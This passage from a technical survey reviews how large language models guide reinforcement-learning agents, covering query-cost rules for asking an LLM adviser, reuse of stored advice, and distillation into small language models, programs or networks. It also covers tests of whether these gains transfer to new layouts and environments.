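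Sampling makes the problem worse. If the LLM gives an action a probability of 0.001, five sampled proposals will include it only 0.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent can't choose the action and DQN's target ignores it, so the Q-network rarely gets a chance to learn that it is good. If the LLM never proposes the action, more experience won't help. This is a realistic risk, since GPT-4o gave the same answer 200 times in Jang and colleagues' test. Letting the agent occasionally try an action outside the list would ensure that no action is ruled out completely.

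Asking for more proposals helps up to a point. With the 7B model, success on the training tasks was 62% with five proposals, 77% with ten and 65% with fifteen. Yan and colleagues suggest that a longer list is more likely to contain the best action but also brings in actions that the Q-network was never trained on.

The distillation loss, KL(teacher ‖ student), is less strict because it has no term for an action to which the teacher gives zero probability. KL(π ‖ p_LLM) is infinite if the policy ever takes such an action. The weight on distillation can also fall to zero, whereas this agent needs an LLM even after training because its Q-network only ranks the LLM's proposals. That LLM can be smaller than the one used in training. On its own, Qwen 1.5 4B never succeeded on the training tasks, but it reached 35% with a Q-network trained on the 7B model's proposals.

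Other methods limit or extend the prior's influence. *PriorZero* (2026) uses the LLM's prior only at the first move of a search through possible futures and leaves later moves to a learned model of the environment. Liu and colleagues note that Yan and colleagues' approach suits only text actions or short lists of actions. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025) extends that approach to continuous control by having the LLM suggest a named action, such as turning left, while a learned policy sets the exact movement. In *CAMEL* (2025), policies written by an LLM restrict the range of movements that a simulated robot tries during training. This helped a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", but the LLM wrote a poor policy for a two-legged walker. The student walker still did about as well as it would have without the LLM's policy.

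*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) degraded the prior of an LLM agent on a file-reading task and found that performance dropped most when the prior was confident and wrong. Performance fell gradually as the prior became noisier or gave every option the same probability.

### When a call is worth its price

A student that can't fully trust its adviser may do better by asking less often. Suppose it would take action a₀ without advice. If it asks, the LLM gives reply y with probability p(y), and the student then takes action d(y). This may be the advised action, or its own choice if it rejects the advice. The expected gain from asking is

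Δ = Σ p(y) × [Q(d(y)) − Q(a₀)],

summed over the possible replies. A reply that leaves the decision unchanged adds nothing. The call is therefore worth making only if Δ exceeds its price c, expressed in units of return.

Suppose the student is about to turn left at a junction. It estimates a 70% chance that the LLM will also recommend left, a 20% chance that it will recommend a right turn worth 0.10 more, and a 10% chance that its reply will be unusable. The expected gain from a query is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so the student should query the LLM if the penalty for a call is 0.01 but not if it is 0.05.

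Many systems use a simpler trigger, the student's uncertainty. *When to ASK* (2026) runs the policy network several times with random parts switched off and consults a language model if the outputs are too uncertain. This takes little computation, but it can send the questions to the wrong states:

- **A corridor.** The student doesn't know whether its return from here will be 0.2 or 0.8, but either way moving forward is 0.1 better than anything else. The standard deviation is 0.3, yet advice is worth nothing because it can't improve the decision.
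- **A junction.** Going left is worth 0.50 for certain. Going right is worth 0.45 with probability 0.9 and 0.90 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.495, so the student goes left. Perfect advice would change that decision one time in ten and gain 0.40, which makes it worth 0.04. The standard deviation of the right turn's value is only 0.135.

With a trigger set at 0.2, the student would query the LLM in the corridor but not at the junction. The student's uncertainty also does not indicate whether the LLM's advice would be correct.

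*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller that uses the expected gain, Δ, to decide when to ask the LLM. The controller predicts the LLM's possible replies and estimates Δ from several copies of the student's value network. Because this estimate may be wrong, the controller subtracts an error margin β and asks only if the result is at least c.

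This rule relies on values that the student is still learning, which are least reliable early in training, when advice could help most. It also counts only the gain from the current decision, even though a call that leads to the student's first success may improve everything it learns afterwards.

### Always asking, rarely asking and never asking

Shihab and colleagues tested the controller on two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as advisers. Each reply named a single primitive action. All students began from the same warm start and played 60 episodes of at most 64 steps, with 20 random seeds. The table shows the average return and total calls with the smaller adviser.

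| Strategy | GoToObj: return / calls | GoToLocal: return / calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 / 0 | 0.124 / 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 / 3,408 | 0.054 / 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 / 557 | 0.111 / 585 |
| Ask when the gain exceeds the price, no margin | 0.117 / 139 | 0.107 / 156 |
| The same rule with a margin | 0.122 / 75 | 0.116 / 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks, because the adviser's poor choices replaced those of a student that was improving. On GoToObj, the rule with a margin beat never asking by 0.029 (95% interval ±0.016) and used about 98% fewer calls than always asking. The 7B adviser gave almost the same result, a return of 0.123 with 82 calls. On GoToLocal, neither adviser brought a gain, but the controller still made about 60 useless calls.

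A fresh set of runs tested whether the controller had picked good moments to ask by giving two simpler strategies the same number of calls. With about 87 calls to the smaller adviser on GoToObj, the controller scored 0.116, calling at random moments scored 0.097, and making all the calls at the start scored 0.106. The controller's lead over early calls was 0.010 ± 0.018, which could easily be chance, and it had no clear lead over them in the other three combinations of task and adviser. Early calls also beat never asking on GoToObj. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making a small number of calls rather than from their exact timing.

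However, the early schedule's call budget came from the controller, which had found a useful number of calls on its own. Raising the penalty per call also reduced how many calls the controller made. On GoToObj, it made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01, and none with a penalty of 0.05.

Shihab and colleagues proved that, with a valid margin, the controller never makes a call that costs more than its expected gain, but this guarantee had no practical use here. The margin that satisfied the proof was about 2.14, more than the maximum of 1 that a successful episode can earn, so the controller never asked. The good result came from a margin of about 0.002. When the estimated gain was positive, this smaller margin covered the actual error in only 47% of cases, against a target of 90%. Calibrating those cases separately raised coverage to 85%.

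Under a further test, the student follows a reply only if a cautious estimate of the advised action's value comes close enough to an optimistic estimate of the best action's value. When the team corrupted half the replies, the student followed about 47% of the corrupted ones and 65% of the correct ones. Switching the test off raised the average return by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other, so rejecting good advice reduced the return more than following bad advice did.

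These experiments cover only the very beginning of learning. Sixty episodes last at most 3,840 steps, whereas Jain and Grossmann's PPO agent needed about a million steps to succeed half the time on GoToObj. When Shihab and colleagues extended training to 500 episodes, the lead over never asking shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022.

The advisers were also small, and the 7B model was hardly better than the 1.5B one when the student always followed its advice. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved about 96% of Lee and colleagues' MiniGrid episodes by itself, so always asking a stronger model could well beat never asking. The comparison with early calls is harder to discount, because any method for choosing good moments to ask should beat making the same number of calls at the start.

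Uncertainty may be a better trigger for asking once a policy has finished training, because a student early in training is uncertain almost everywhere. In another of Shihab and colleagues' experiments, an uncertainty trigger fired at nearly every state on GoToObj. The student scored 0.071 after 3,362 calls, while one that never asked scored 0.188. In a trained policy, high uncertainty is more likely to mark an unfamiliar situation. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) reports that an extended version of the *When to ASK* method beat both the original and PPO alone in three environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

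### Reusing old answers

Storing an answer makes the call more valuable because the answer can be reused. Suppose a reply is good with probability η, improves a decision by g, and serves m visits to the same situation, and the penalty for making the call is c. Shihab and colleagues show that the call is worth at least ηmg − c, provided that a bad reply does no harm because the student falls back on its own choice. With η at 0.7, g at 0.02 and c at 0.03, this lower bound is negative for one use (0.014 − 0.03) and positive for four (0.056 − 0.03).

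Without a way to reject bad replies, reuse multiplies losses as well as gains. If each use of a bad reply causes a loss of l, the call is worth m[ηg − (1 − η)l] − c. With l at 0.05, the bracketed term is −0.001, so more reuse lowers the call's value.

Toral and Lazebnik (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*, tested a simple way to reuse an LLM's advice. Their system stores the LLM's action under a hash, a short code that identifies the state. When the agent seeks advice in that state again, it repeats the stored action up to three times before the system makes a new query. The probability of seeking advice starts at 1, falls to 0.1 over the first 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and stays there. The stored actions are the LLM's actual answers, unlike the output of the surrogate that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues used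 for subgoals.

The study tested DQN, PPO and A2C student agents on Blackjack, Connect Four and Snake, with Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-R1 14B as tutors. Agents reused earlier answers an average of 901 times in Blackjack, 172 times in Connect Four and 97 times in Snake. Under the decay schedule, they would have asked for advice about 2,850, 1,450 and 1,250 times, so reuse replaced roughly 32%, 12% and 8% of the calls. Reuse saves fewer calls in games with many possible positions because exact repeats are rare.

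Reuse saves more time when the tutor answers slowly. In Blackjack, it saved 37 minutes with Llama and 450 minutes with DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before each answer. Training with any tutor still took much longer than training without one.

Toral and Lazebnik conclude that tutoring significantly reduces the number of steps needed to learn and that reuse shortens training further. Their detailed scores give little support for the first claim. Each score is the area under the learning curve, so faster learning raises it. Tutored agents beat the untutored baseline in only 15 of 40 comparisons, and six of those wins came from DQN in Snake, where the baseline was unusually weak. Reuse raised the score in ten of 20 pairs and lowered it in the other ten. The results show that reuse saves time, but with only three repetitions of each experiment, they don't show whether it improves or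 harms learning.

Matching broader descriptions instead of exact states would let the agent reuse more advice, but it might repeat an answer in the wrong situation. The caption "Agent sees a red key, a blue key, a blue door" is the same whether or not the agent already holds a key. Toral and Lazebnik took their limit of three from a 2020 study by Changxi Zhu and colleagues, which also proposed reusing advice only if it had led to a higher Q value. That rule would be safer because the agent can drop a bad answer after one try instead of repeating it until it reaches a fixed limit.

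### Asking only about critical states

An LLM can also choose the important moments afterwards, from recordings that show how each attempt ended. Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call their version policy modulation. It starts with a PPO agent that has stopped improving. A program turns the agent's recorded attempts into text, and GPT-4o marks the critical states, where the action strongly affects later reward. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, these include moments when the ball is heading for a spot the racket may not reach in time.

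GPT-4o then suggests a better action for each critical state, and the system stores it in a lookup table. During further training, the agent takes the stored action in states listed in the table and follows its own policy elsewhere. GPT-4o can also score the agent's action in these states. The system multiplies this score by 0.5 in Pong or 0.1 in the robot tasks and adds the result to the environment's reward.

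The table shows average returns in Pong and three simulated walking tasks. RICE is an earlier method that trains a separate network to find critical states and has the agent explore from them.

| Method | Pong | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO agent | 0.3 | 3,572 | 3,640 | 5,865 |
| RICE | 0.3 | 3,756 | 3,722 | 5,932 |
| Corrected actions only | 0.4 | 3,842 | 3,804 | 6,024 |
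| LLM rewards only | 0.5 | 3,891 | 3,957 | 6,102 |
| Both | 0.8 | 3,987 | 4,206 | 6,250 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in Pong means the agent won about 90% of the time instead of 65%. In the walking tasks, the gains over the original agent were 7% to 16%. Using both kinds of guidance worked best in every environment.

The choice of states explains only part of the improvement. Tan and colleagues also had the LLM assign rewards in critical states picked by a trained network, and in Hopper this kept about 72% of the gain achieved when the LLM picked the states itself. They did not test the same amount of guidance in randomly chosen states. Shihab and colleagues did make that comparison, and their controller showed only a limited advantage.

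The lookup table suits Pong better than a walking robot. In Pong, the ball and rackets move on an 80-by-80 grid, so the same state can come up again. A walking robot's position and speed are continuous numbers that almost never repeat exactly, so the number of corrections depends on how similar two states must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too strict, the agent never uses the advice, and if it is too loose, the agent applies a correction meant for a different stride. Training PPO on substituted actions also brings back the problem that Bonetta and colleagues avoided with a separate copying loss.

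## Small language models and programs as students

A 24,000-parameter network that copies an LLM's choices keeps only the choices, not the steps behind them. It can learn to fetch the key first, but nobody can find the rule "a locked door needs a key" in its parameters. Two other kinds of student can keep some of those steps. A small language model can write out a subgoal or its reasoning before it acts, and a program can hold the LLM's rules as code that a person can read and change.

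### One small model for subgoals, another for actions

ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 types of elementary science task, such as boiling a substance or finding out which trait of a plant is dominant. The agent reads descriptions, types actions and earns a score from 0 to 100. *Sub-Goal Distillation* (Hashemzadeh, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to prepare training data from expert solutions, some of them more than 100 actions long. ChatGPT divided each solution into segments and labelled every segment with a subgoal written as a function call, such as `fill(metal pot, water)`. ChatGPT sometimes skipped or added actions, so a program compared its segments with the expert's list, deleted the added actions and asked ChatGPT for new subgoals for the skipped ones.

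The team then trained two copies of FLAN-T5-Large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. One copy predicts the next subgoal from the task and the last ten actions and observations. The other predicts the next action from the same information plus the subgoal. Neither copy needs ChatGPT after training.

This pair scored 65.4 on average. A single model, the same size as each of the pair and trained to imitate expert actions without subgoals, scored 46.3 according to the paper's table and 48.7 according to its text, so the subgoals added about 17 to 19 points. Both students learned from experts, which makes this better evidence for the LLM's contribution than a comparison with a learner that starts from nothing, although the pair also has twice as many parameters. SwiftSage, an agent that calls ChatGPT during the game when its small model struggles, scored lower than the pair on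 average, at 62.2, but higher on tasks that took the expert more than 50 actions, at 58.0 compared with 45.4.

The subgoal model caused most of the failures. In one task, the agent had to fill a jug with water in the kitchen. It reached the kitchen, but the next subgoal was to focus on a fountain, and that action ended the game with a score of 0. Giving the action model random subgoals at every step cut the average score to 6.4, which shows that it relies on its subgoals. A person can therefore learn something about why the agent acts as it does by reading the current subgoal. With the two smallest versions of FLAN-T5, students did slightly better without subgoals, probably because the small subgoal models produced poor ones. When trained on only one or two task types per area of science, the pair of models scored 27.7 on the remaining types, compared with 15.3 for the single model.

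### Correcting only the first error

Expert solutions don't show a student how to continue after its own mistakes. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, had the student attempt each task and the teacher intervene as little as possible. Their main student was Qwen2.5 7B and the teacher was the 72B version. At each step, the student writes a thought and a piece of code, which may call a search engine, and then reads the result. Training has four stages:

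1. The student imitates complete teacher solutions for 20% of the tasks, which gives it the basic skill of working in steps.
2. It attempts the other tasks alone. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole attempt and replaces the earliest faulty step. The student continues from there, and the teacher may correct it again if it makes another mistake.
3. The student trains on corrected attempts that ended in the right answer.
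4. It then practises by reinforcement learning, starting just before its original error. A correct final answer earns the full reward. Otherwise, the student earns 0.5 for matching the teacher's correction or 0.1 for a well-formed step that at least avoids the original error.

Across eight benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions, the student averaged 52.3 and its teacher 51.1. Training the student to imitate full teacher solutions for the same number of tasks gave an average of 43.0, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 48.2. Training on corrected attempts alone gave 46.1, so the final training stage added 6.2 points. Starting that stage from the beginning of each task instead of just before the error lowered the average to 48.4.

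Lyu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for correcting first errors. If a student that copies its teacher errs with probability ε in each state the teacher visits, its expected number of errors over H steps can exceed the teacher's by up to εH(H − 1)/2. For a student whose first errors are corrected, they prove a bound of εH. At ε = 0.02 and H = 30, the two bounds are 8.7 and 0.6 errors. However, ε in the second bound is the error rate in the states the *student* visits. Training has to keep that rate low, and the proof doesn't show that correcting first errors does so.

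The method needs few teacher calls, since most tasks that needed help took a single correction. However, it has to restart an attempt from the middle, which is easy in a text task or a simulator but may be impossible on a live computer network. The attempts were also short, at most eight steps.

### On-policy distillation, token by token

On-policy distillation of language models gives the student feedback on every token it writes. The student plays an episode, writing its thoughts and actions. The teacher only computes, at each point in this text, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. A failed episode with thousands of tokens therefore provides thousands of corrections instead of the single 0 that a sparse reward would give.

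The direction of the divergence affects how quickly the student learns actions it rarely tries. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, the forward divergence KL(q ‖ p) averages over the teacher's outputs, and the reverse divergence KL(p ‖ q) averages over the student's. In practice, the reverse version often scores only the tokens the student produced. Suppose the right action has a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.001 under the student. The student has only a 0.8% chance of trying that action in eight attempts. Otherwise, it learns that the actions it tried were poor, but not which action was right. The forward version raises the probability of the right action immediately.

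Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, found that reverse distillation on mathematics problems was stable when teacher and student came from the same model family. With a teacher from another family, performance dropped and the student's answers grew longer and longer within about 100 training steps. In their remedy, the teacher supplies its most likely next token at every point in the student's text. The student learns from these tokens and from reward, and the weight on the teacher falls to zero, much as in LLM4Teach. Using more of the teacher's distribution brought no consistent gain, so the method loses little when an LLM's interface reveals few probabilities.

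### When errors pile up over many turns

An agent's mistakes also change what it sees next. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation from a 30B teacher to train Qwen3 1.7B on ALFWorld, the household text game, which allows 30 turns in these studies. The student's final success rate was 0.3%. In the student-teacher pairs they examined turn by turn, the divergence between student and teacher grew as the episode went on. They attribute this to the student's errors, which lead it into situations the teacher would rarely reach, where the teacher's probabilities are an unreliable guide.

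The team therefore lengthened the episodes gradually. The student begins with one turn and gains another after every two training steps, reaching 30 turns after about 60 steps. Another version replays a successful teacher solution almost to the end, lets the student finish, and then moves the starting point backward. In the key-and-door room, the student would start beside the goal tile, then in the doorway, then next to the key. With either version, the 1.7B student reached about 24–25%, compared with 39.6% for its teacher. A 4B student, which had not collapsed, gained at most two points on average across three benchmarks.

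*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) also reports a mismatch that grows over the episode and persists despite longer training. To address it, the paper mixes teacher turns into the student's episodes and gradually phases them out.

Small students don't always collapse. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) reports that plain on-policy distillation from a 32B teacher raised a 1.7B student's success rate from 8% to 44% on familiar types of ALFWorld room, where the teacher itself succeeded 47% of the time. When the teacher received a graph as extra context while scoring the student's attempts, the student reached 92%. Giving the teacher better information may therefore matter more than choosing a teacher that performs the task well.

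Even when training is stable, it can leave important mistakes uncorrected. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a solver with access to ALFWorld's full state to compute the shortest remaining solution after every action. It calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that solution longer or the task impossible. Across three Qwen3 models, 59% of failed attempts contained such a mistake, and the first one typically came between turns 8 and 12. The models then spent about 20 more turns without recovering.

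Most of these mistakes were repairable. The team replayed 72 failures of Qwen3 8B, and without help the replays succeeded 8% of the time. Correcting the first pivotal mistake raised the success rate to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action on the next two turns raised it almost as much, to 58%.

The student learned little about either remedy from on-policy distillation. Distillation cut failures from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures that followed a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The probability of the mistaken action dropped from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn examined, as would be expected with the reverse divergence. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, so a larger teacher might have done better.

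In the method from He and colleagues, a teacher model identifies likely mistakes and supplies a good action for each of those turns and the next few. Training uses the reverse divergence to discourage the mistake and the forward divergence to teach recovery. The 8B student trained this way recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as with standard distillation.

### Passing the teacher and falling back

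A student can also overtake its teacher during distillation and then lose part of its lead. In *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Gemma model started at 16.5% on ALFWorld and reached 82.8%, above the 68.9% of its 31B teacher, but fell back to 73.7% by the end of training.

This happens because the loss pulls every probability toward the teacher's. If the student gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, training lowers it, even when that action has just led to success. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds in 9.9%. If it improves on the weak decision faster than it gets worse on the strong one, its success rate rises to 82%, then falls toward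 69% as both probabilities approach the teacher's.

Saving the parameters at the peak helps, but different tasks peak at different times. The Gemma student's success rate on tasks that involve looking at an object under a light peaked at 74% after 15 updates and fell to 28% by the end, while its success rate on cooling and heating tasks peaked after 30 updates and held. To fix this, the team leaves out the teacher's signal for an action if the episode succeeded and the teacher rates the action lower than the student does. An extra loss term pushes the action's probability back up if it falls below 0.5. The method needs no information beyond whether each episode succeeded. The final students beat even the best intermediate version from ordinary distillation in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

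Another kind of collapse begins with text that the teacher scores highly but rarely generates. On mathematics problems, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found that a teacher gave its best scores to the student's longest and most repetitive answers. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit. Ignoring such answers during training reduced the problem, and a warm start on worked solutions prevented it. Wang and colleagues also saw runaway answer lengths in ALFWorld, so the problem can occur in agents too.

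In Cui and colleagues' successful runs, distillation made correct answers much more likely, but the trained student solved only problems that the original student could already solve within 1,024 tries. If the same holds for agents, a student that never finds the key before training needs demonstrations or named actions as well as scores on its own attempts.

### PromptPO: asking for the policy itself

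An LLM that can write reward code can also write the policy. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested this with a method called PromptPO and the LLM Gemini 3 Pro. The LLM receives Python descriptions of the states and actions and the code of the environment's reward function, but no account of how actions change the state. The method then runs in a loop:

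1. The LLM writes a program that summarises an episode, for example with averages and extremes of useful quantities.
2. It writes ten candidate policies, each a Python class with a function that takes an observation and returns an action.
3. The system runs all ten in the environment and picks the one with the highest return.
4. The LLM compares this policy with earlier winners in three or four sentences, then uses the comparison and the past winners' code to write ten new candidates.

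The team compared PromptPO with the best of several reinforcement-learning algorithms in 19 environments. PromptPO matched or beat that algorithm in 15, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as many interactions. The 15 include two environments where neither approach found a good policy, so 13 is a fairer count of PromptPO's successes.

Many standard environments appear in LLMs' training data. In one maze, the LLM reproduced the published layout from memory, so the researchers drew a new one. They also generated five 10×10 grids called NoiseWorld. In these grids, the agent loses a point per step and earns 1,000 for reaching the far corner within 100 steps. Some cells sometimes hold the agent in place, some may send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a penalty of 1,000. The LLM receives a number for each cell's type but not its meaning.

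The programs it wrote for these grids contained planning algorithms. One was value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every cell by

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)],

where P̂ is the probability of each outcome, estimated from past moves. If three of four attempts to leave a sticky cell succeeded, the estimate is 0.75, and leaving takes 1.33 steps on average. Crossing that cell is then better than a detour of two extra steps. The program plans again at every move. The student therefore keeps a procedure for working out decisions, which a network trained to copy actions on one grid would not have.

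On three of the grids, the best policy came from the first batch of ten, and later rounds of feedback did not improve on it. The other two grids require the agent to visit one special cell and then another before the goal gives a reward. This is the key-and-door problem with the names removed, and neither PromptPO nor reinforcement learning solved it. When the prompt explained the two cells, PromptPO found a near-optimal policy. Knowing that keys come before doors apparently helps the LLM little when nothing in the environment is called a key.

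All four losses were in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the torque, or turning force, at each joint. The LLM wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further a measurement is from its target. These controllers work well in Meta-World, where an action moves the robot's gripper by a chosen distance, and PromptPO needed far fewer interactions than reinforcement learning on all four tasks there. They are often too simple for a walking robot, which has to coordinate several joints whose movements affect one another.

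### Program Distillation: 27 tasks and ten LLMs

Zheng and colleagues used a similar loop in *Program Distillation*. The LLM starts from a working but poor program, proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that improve the score. A supervising program prompts the LLM to continue if it stalls or stops early. The final program runs without the LLM. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. All the LLMs listed used the same harness (software that lets an LLM use tools and run experiments), except in the row marked "Codex".

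| Student | 16 continuous tasks | 11 discrete tasks | All 27 | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5.1 |
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23.0 |
| Program by GLM-5.3 | 0.618 | 0.864 | 0.718 | 38.0 |
| Program by GPT-6 Sol | 0.524 | 0.846 | 0.655 | 16.6 |
| Program by Qwen3.6 35B | 0.343 | 0.588 | 0.443 | 11.8 |
| Program by GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness | 0.374 | 0.600 | 0.466 | 1.8 |

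Programs from five of the ten LLMs beat PPO. Most of the best program's lead comes from tasks with discrete actions, several of which involve finding a route on a known map. The LLM received the environment's configuration and could plan from it, while PPO had to discover the route by trial and error.

The lead on continuous tasks is only 0.03, and PPO was trained with a single seed, so chance could explain it. PPO was also trained for only a million steps per task, which is little for a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls. This may be why the result seems to contradict PromptPO's losses in MuJoCo. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared their programs with the best of PPO, SAC and TD3, and the last two often do better than PPO on such robots. Zheng and colleagues did not include SAC or TD3.

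The speed comparison is also uneven. The best programs finished the test batch in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the PPO networks took 147 seconds on a graphics card, but networks this small often run no faster on a graphics card. Both are fast enough for nearly any controller.

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an LLM's ideas from that of its skill at running experiments. They had GLM-5.3 run the experiments while other LLMs proposed the programs. With Qwen3.6 35B's proposals, the score was 0.646, compared with 0.718 for GLM-5.3's own proposals and 0.443 when Qwen3.6 did everything itself. Switching from Qwen3.6 to GLM-5.3 for the experiments therefore raised the score by 0.203, and switching for the proposals as well added another 0.072.

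Improvement came in jumps, with a run's first successful change accounting for 69% of its total gain on average. Changes to a program's structure and changes to its numbers succeeded about equally often, but structural changes were over five times as likely to bring at least a quarter of the total gain. Running five searches in parallel and keeping the best program for each task raised the score only from 0.718 to 0.746 and took 400 hours.

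### Choosing a student

None of these studies trained all three kinds of student on the same tasks, so the comparison below combines separate results.

| | Small trained network | Small language model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast | Slow, because it writes text before each action | Usually very fast, unless it plans at every step |
| Inspection | Only by testing its behaviour | Its subgoals and reasoning are readable, but may not fully explain its actions | Every rule is readable and editable |
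| Fine control | Best suited to it | Poorly suited to it | Good for simple targets, weaker for joint torques |
| Later learning from reward | Direct, though it can erase copied skills | Possible, but expensive | Numbers are easy to tune; new rules need an LLM or a programmer |

A language model with 1.7 billion parameters is small compared with its teacher, but it is much slower than the CybORG student, which has 64,910 parameters. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so at 50 tokens per action it needs about 170 billion operations, roughly 1.3 million times as many as the CybORG student. At two bytes per parameter, it also takes up 3.4 gigabytes.

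A small language model makes sense as the student when observations and actions are already text, one student has to handle many kinds of task, and about a second per action is acceptable. Household text games and web searches fit this description, but balancing a pole does not.

A program is the obvious first choice for the key-and-door room because the state consists of a few named objects, the rules fit on a page, and a person can check that the agent will get the key before trying the door. Programs are also useful when the agent must learn from few interactions or when somebody has to approve the controller before use. They are harder to write when the input is a camera image, or when the agent sees only part of the room and has to remember the rest.

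A trained network is a better choice than a program for contact, balance and joint torques, and wherever a simulator can supply millions of practice steps. A project can still start with a program and use its behaviour to warm-start a network. The two can also be combined, as in LLM-TALE, where a network corrected the movements of a hand-written controller.

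## Testing whether the gains carry over to other environments

Researchers usually measure a method's gains in the environments where they developed it. Someone with a different task needs to know whether the gains would appear there as well. Papers often treat this as a single matter of "generalisation", but it involves three questions that need different tests:

- **New layouts:** does one trained student cope with rooms it has never seen? To find out, researchers freeze the student's parameters and test it on layouts they kept out of training.
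- **New environments:** does the same recipe produce a good student somewhere else? Here they keep the teacher, prompt and settings fixed, train a new student in each environment, and compare it with one trained there without the LLM.
- **Unfamiliar environments:** does guidance still help when the LLM knows little about the task? This takes an environment whose rules the LLM is unlikely to have read about.

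A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. A student that opens the door in every new layout of the 8×8 room may be useless in a kitchen. The method that trained it could still produce a good kitchen student, but might fail in a factory whose rules nobody has published.

### One student in new layouts

MiniGrid generates a new layout for every episode, so many studies address the first question incidentally. Zhou and colleagues, for example, tested their student policies in randomly generated rooms.

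When training uses a fixed set of layouts, researchers need a separate test set. *RLiD* (2026) trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on one recorded episode from each of 3,297 games in ALFWorld, the household text game. In all three training runs, the student solved all 134 unseen test games, while the same model without this training solved 2.2%. The student had clearly learned more than a list of solutions, but these results don't show how well it would do outside ALFWorld.

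Performance can fall quickly when more than the layout changes. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which Thomas Carta and colleagues trained a 780-million-parameter language model on BabyAI tasks. The model reached a success rate of 80%, but it did worse with new objects and worst when the task or the language of the instructions changed.

Testing in unseen layouts is especially important when the guidance depends on the layout. Nourzad and Joe-Wong's system selects stored attempts according to the current layout, so a good training curve might partly reflect stored routes. Their test in layouts outside training is therefore more informative than the curve.

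### The same recipe on nine networks

Tholl and colleagues addressed the second question in their 2026 study of CybORG, the simulated company network. They built nine more networks with 4 to 12 hosts and adapted the attacker to each. For each network, they trained a new student to copy the LLM and repeated the training in ten runs. They kept the same eight-billion-parameter teacher, prompt structure and settings, except that they shortened the copying phase for small networks.

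They conclude that the method transfers reasonably well, but its advantage over plain PPO varied greatly:

| Hosts | PPO's average compared with the copied student |
|---|---|
| 5 | About level by episode 500 |
| 6, 8 and 9 | About level by episode 1,250 |
| 7 | Ahead from about episode 700 |
| 4, 10, 11 and 12 | The paper describes no catching up |

Across all the networks, including the original, the same method gave a lead over PPO that lasted from about 500 to about 23,000 episodes. Network size doesn't fully explain the difference, since PPO caught up with 5 hosts but apparently not with 4. Even a short lead may be valuable on a real network, where every badly defended episode does damage.

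The copied students also varied less from run to run than PPO did. The paper presents this as an advantage, but at 7 hosts it meant the students were consistently worse than PPO's average.

The experiment shows whether the gains carry over to new environments, but only to closely related ones. The team had developed the prompt on the original network, so the nine new networks were a fair test of it, but all nine used the same simulator and a similar attacker. The experiment doesn't test new layouts in the sense used here, because each student defended the network it had trained on. The subject was also familiar to the LLM, which had trained on cybersecurity texts.

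### One method across very different domains

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) compared ways of getting a reward from an LLM in four dissimilar domains: web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and a robot arm seen through a camera. They averaged results over ten training runs and took the learning settings from earlier work instead of tuning them.

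Asking the LLM to compare pairs of observations, as Motif does, was the only method that worked in all four domains. Asking it to score single observations did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Rewards based on the similarity between an observation and a written goal, the idea behind ELLM, did worst overall.

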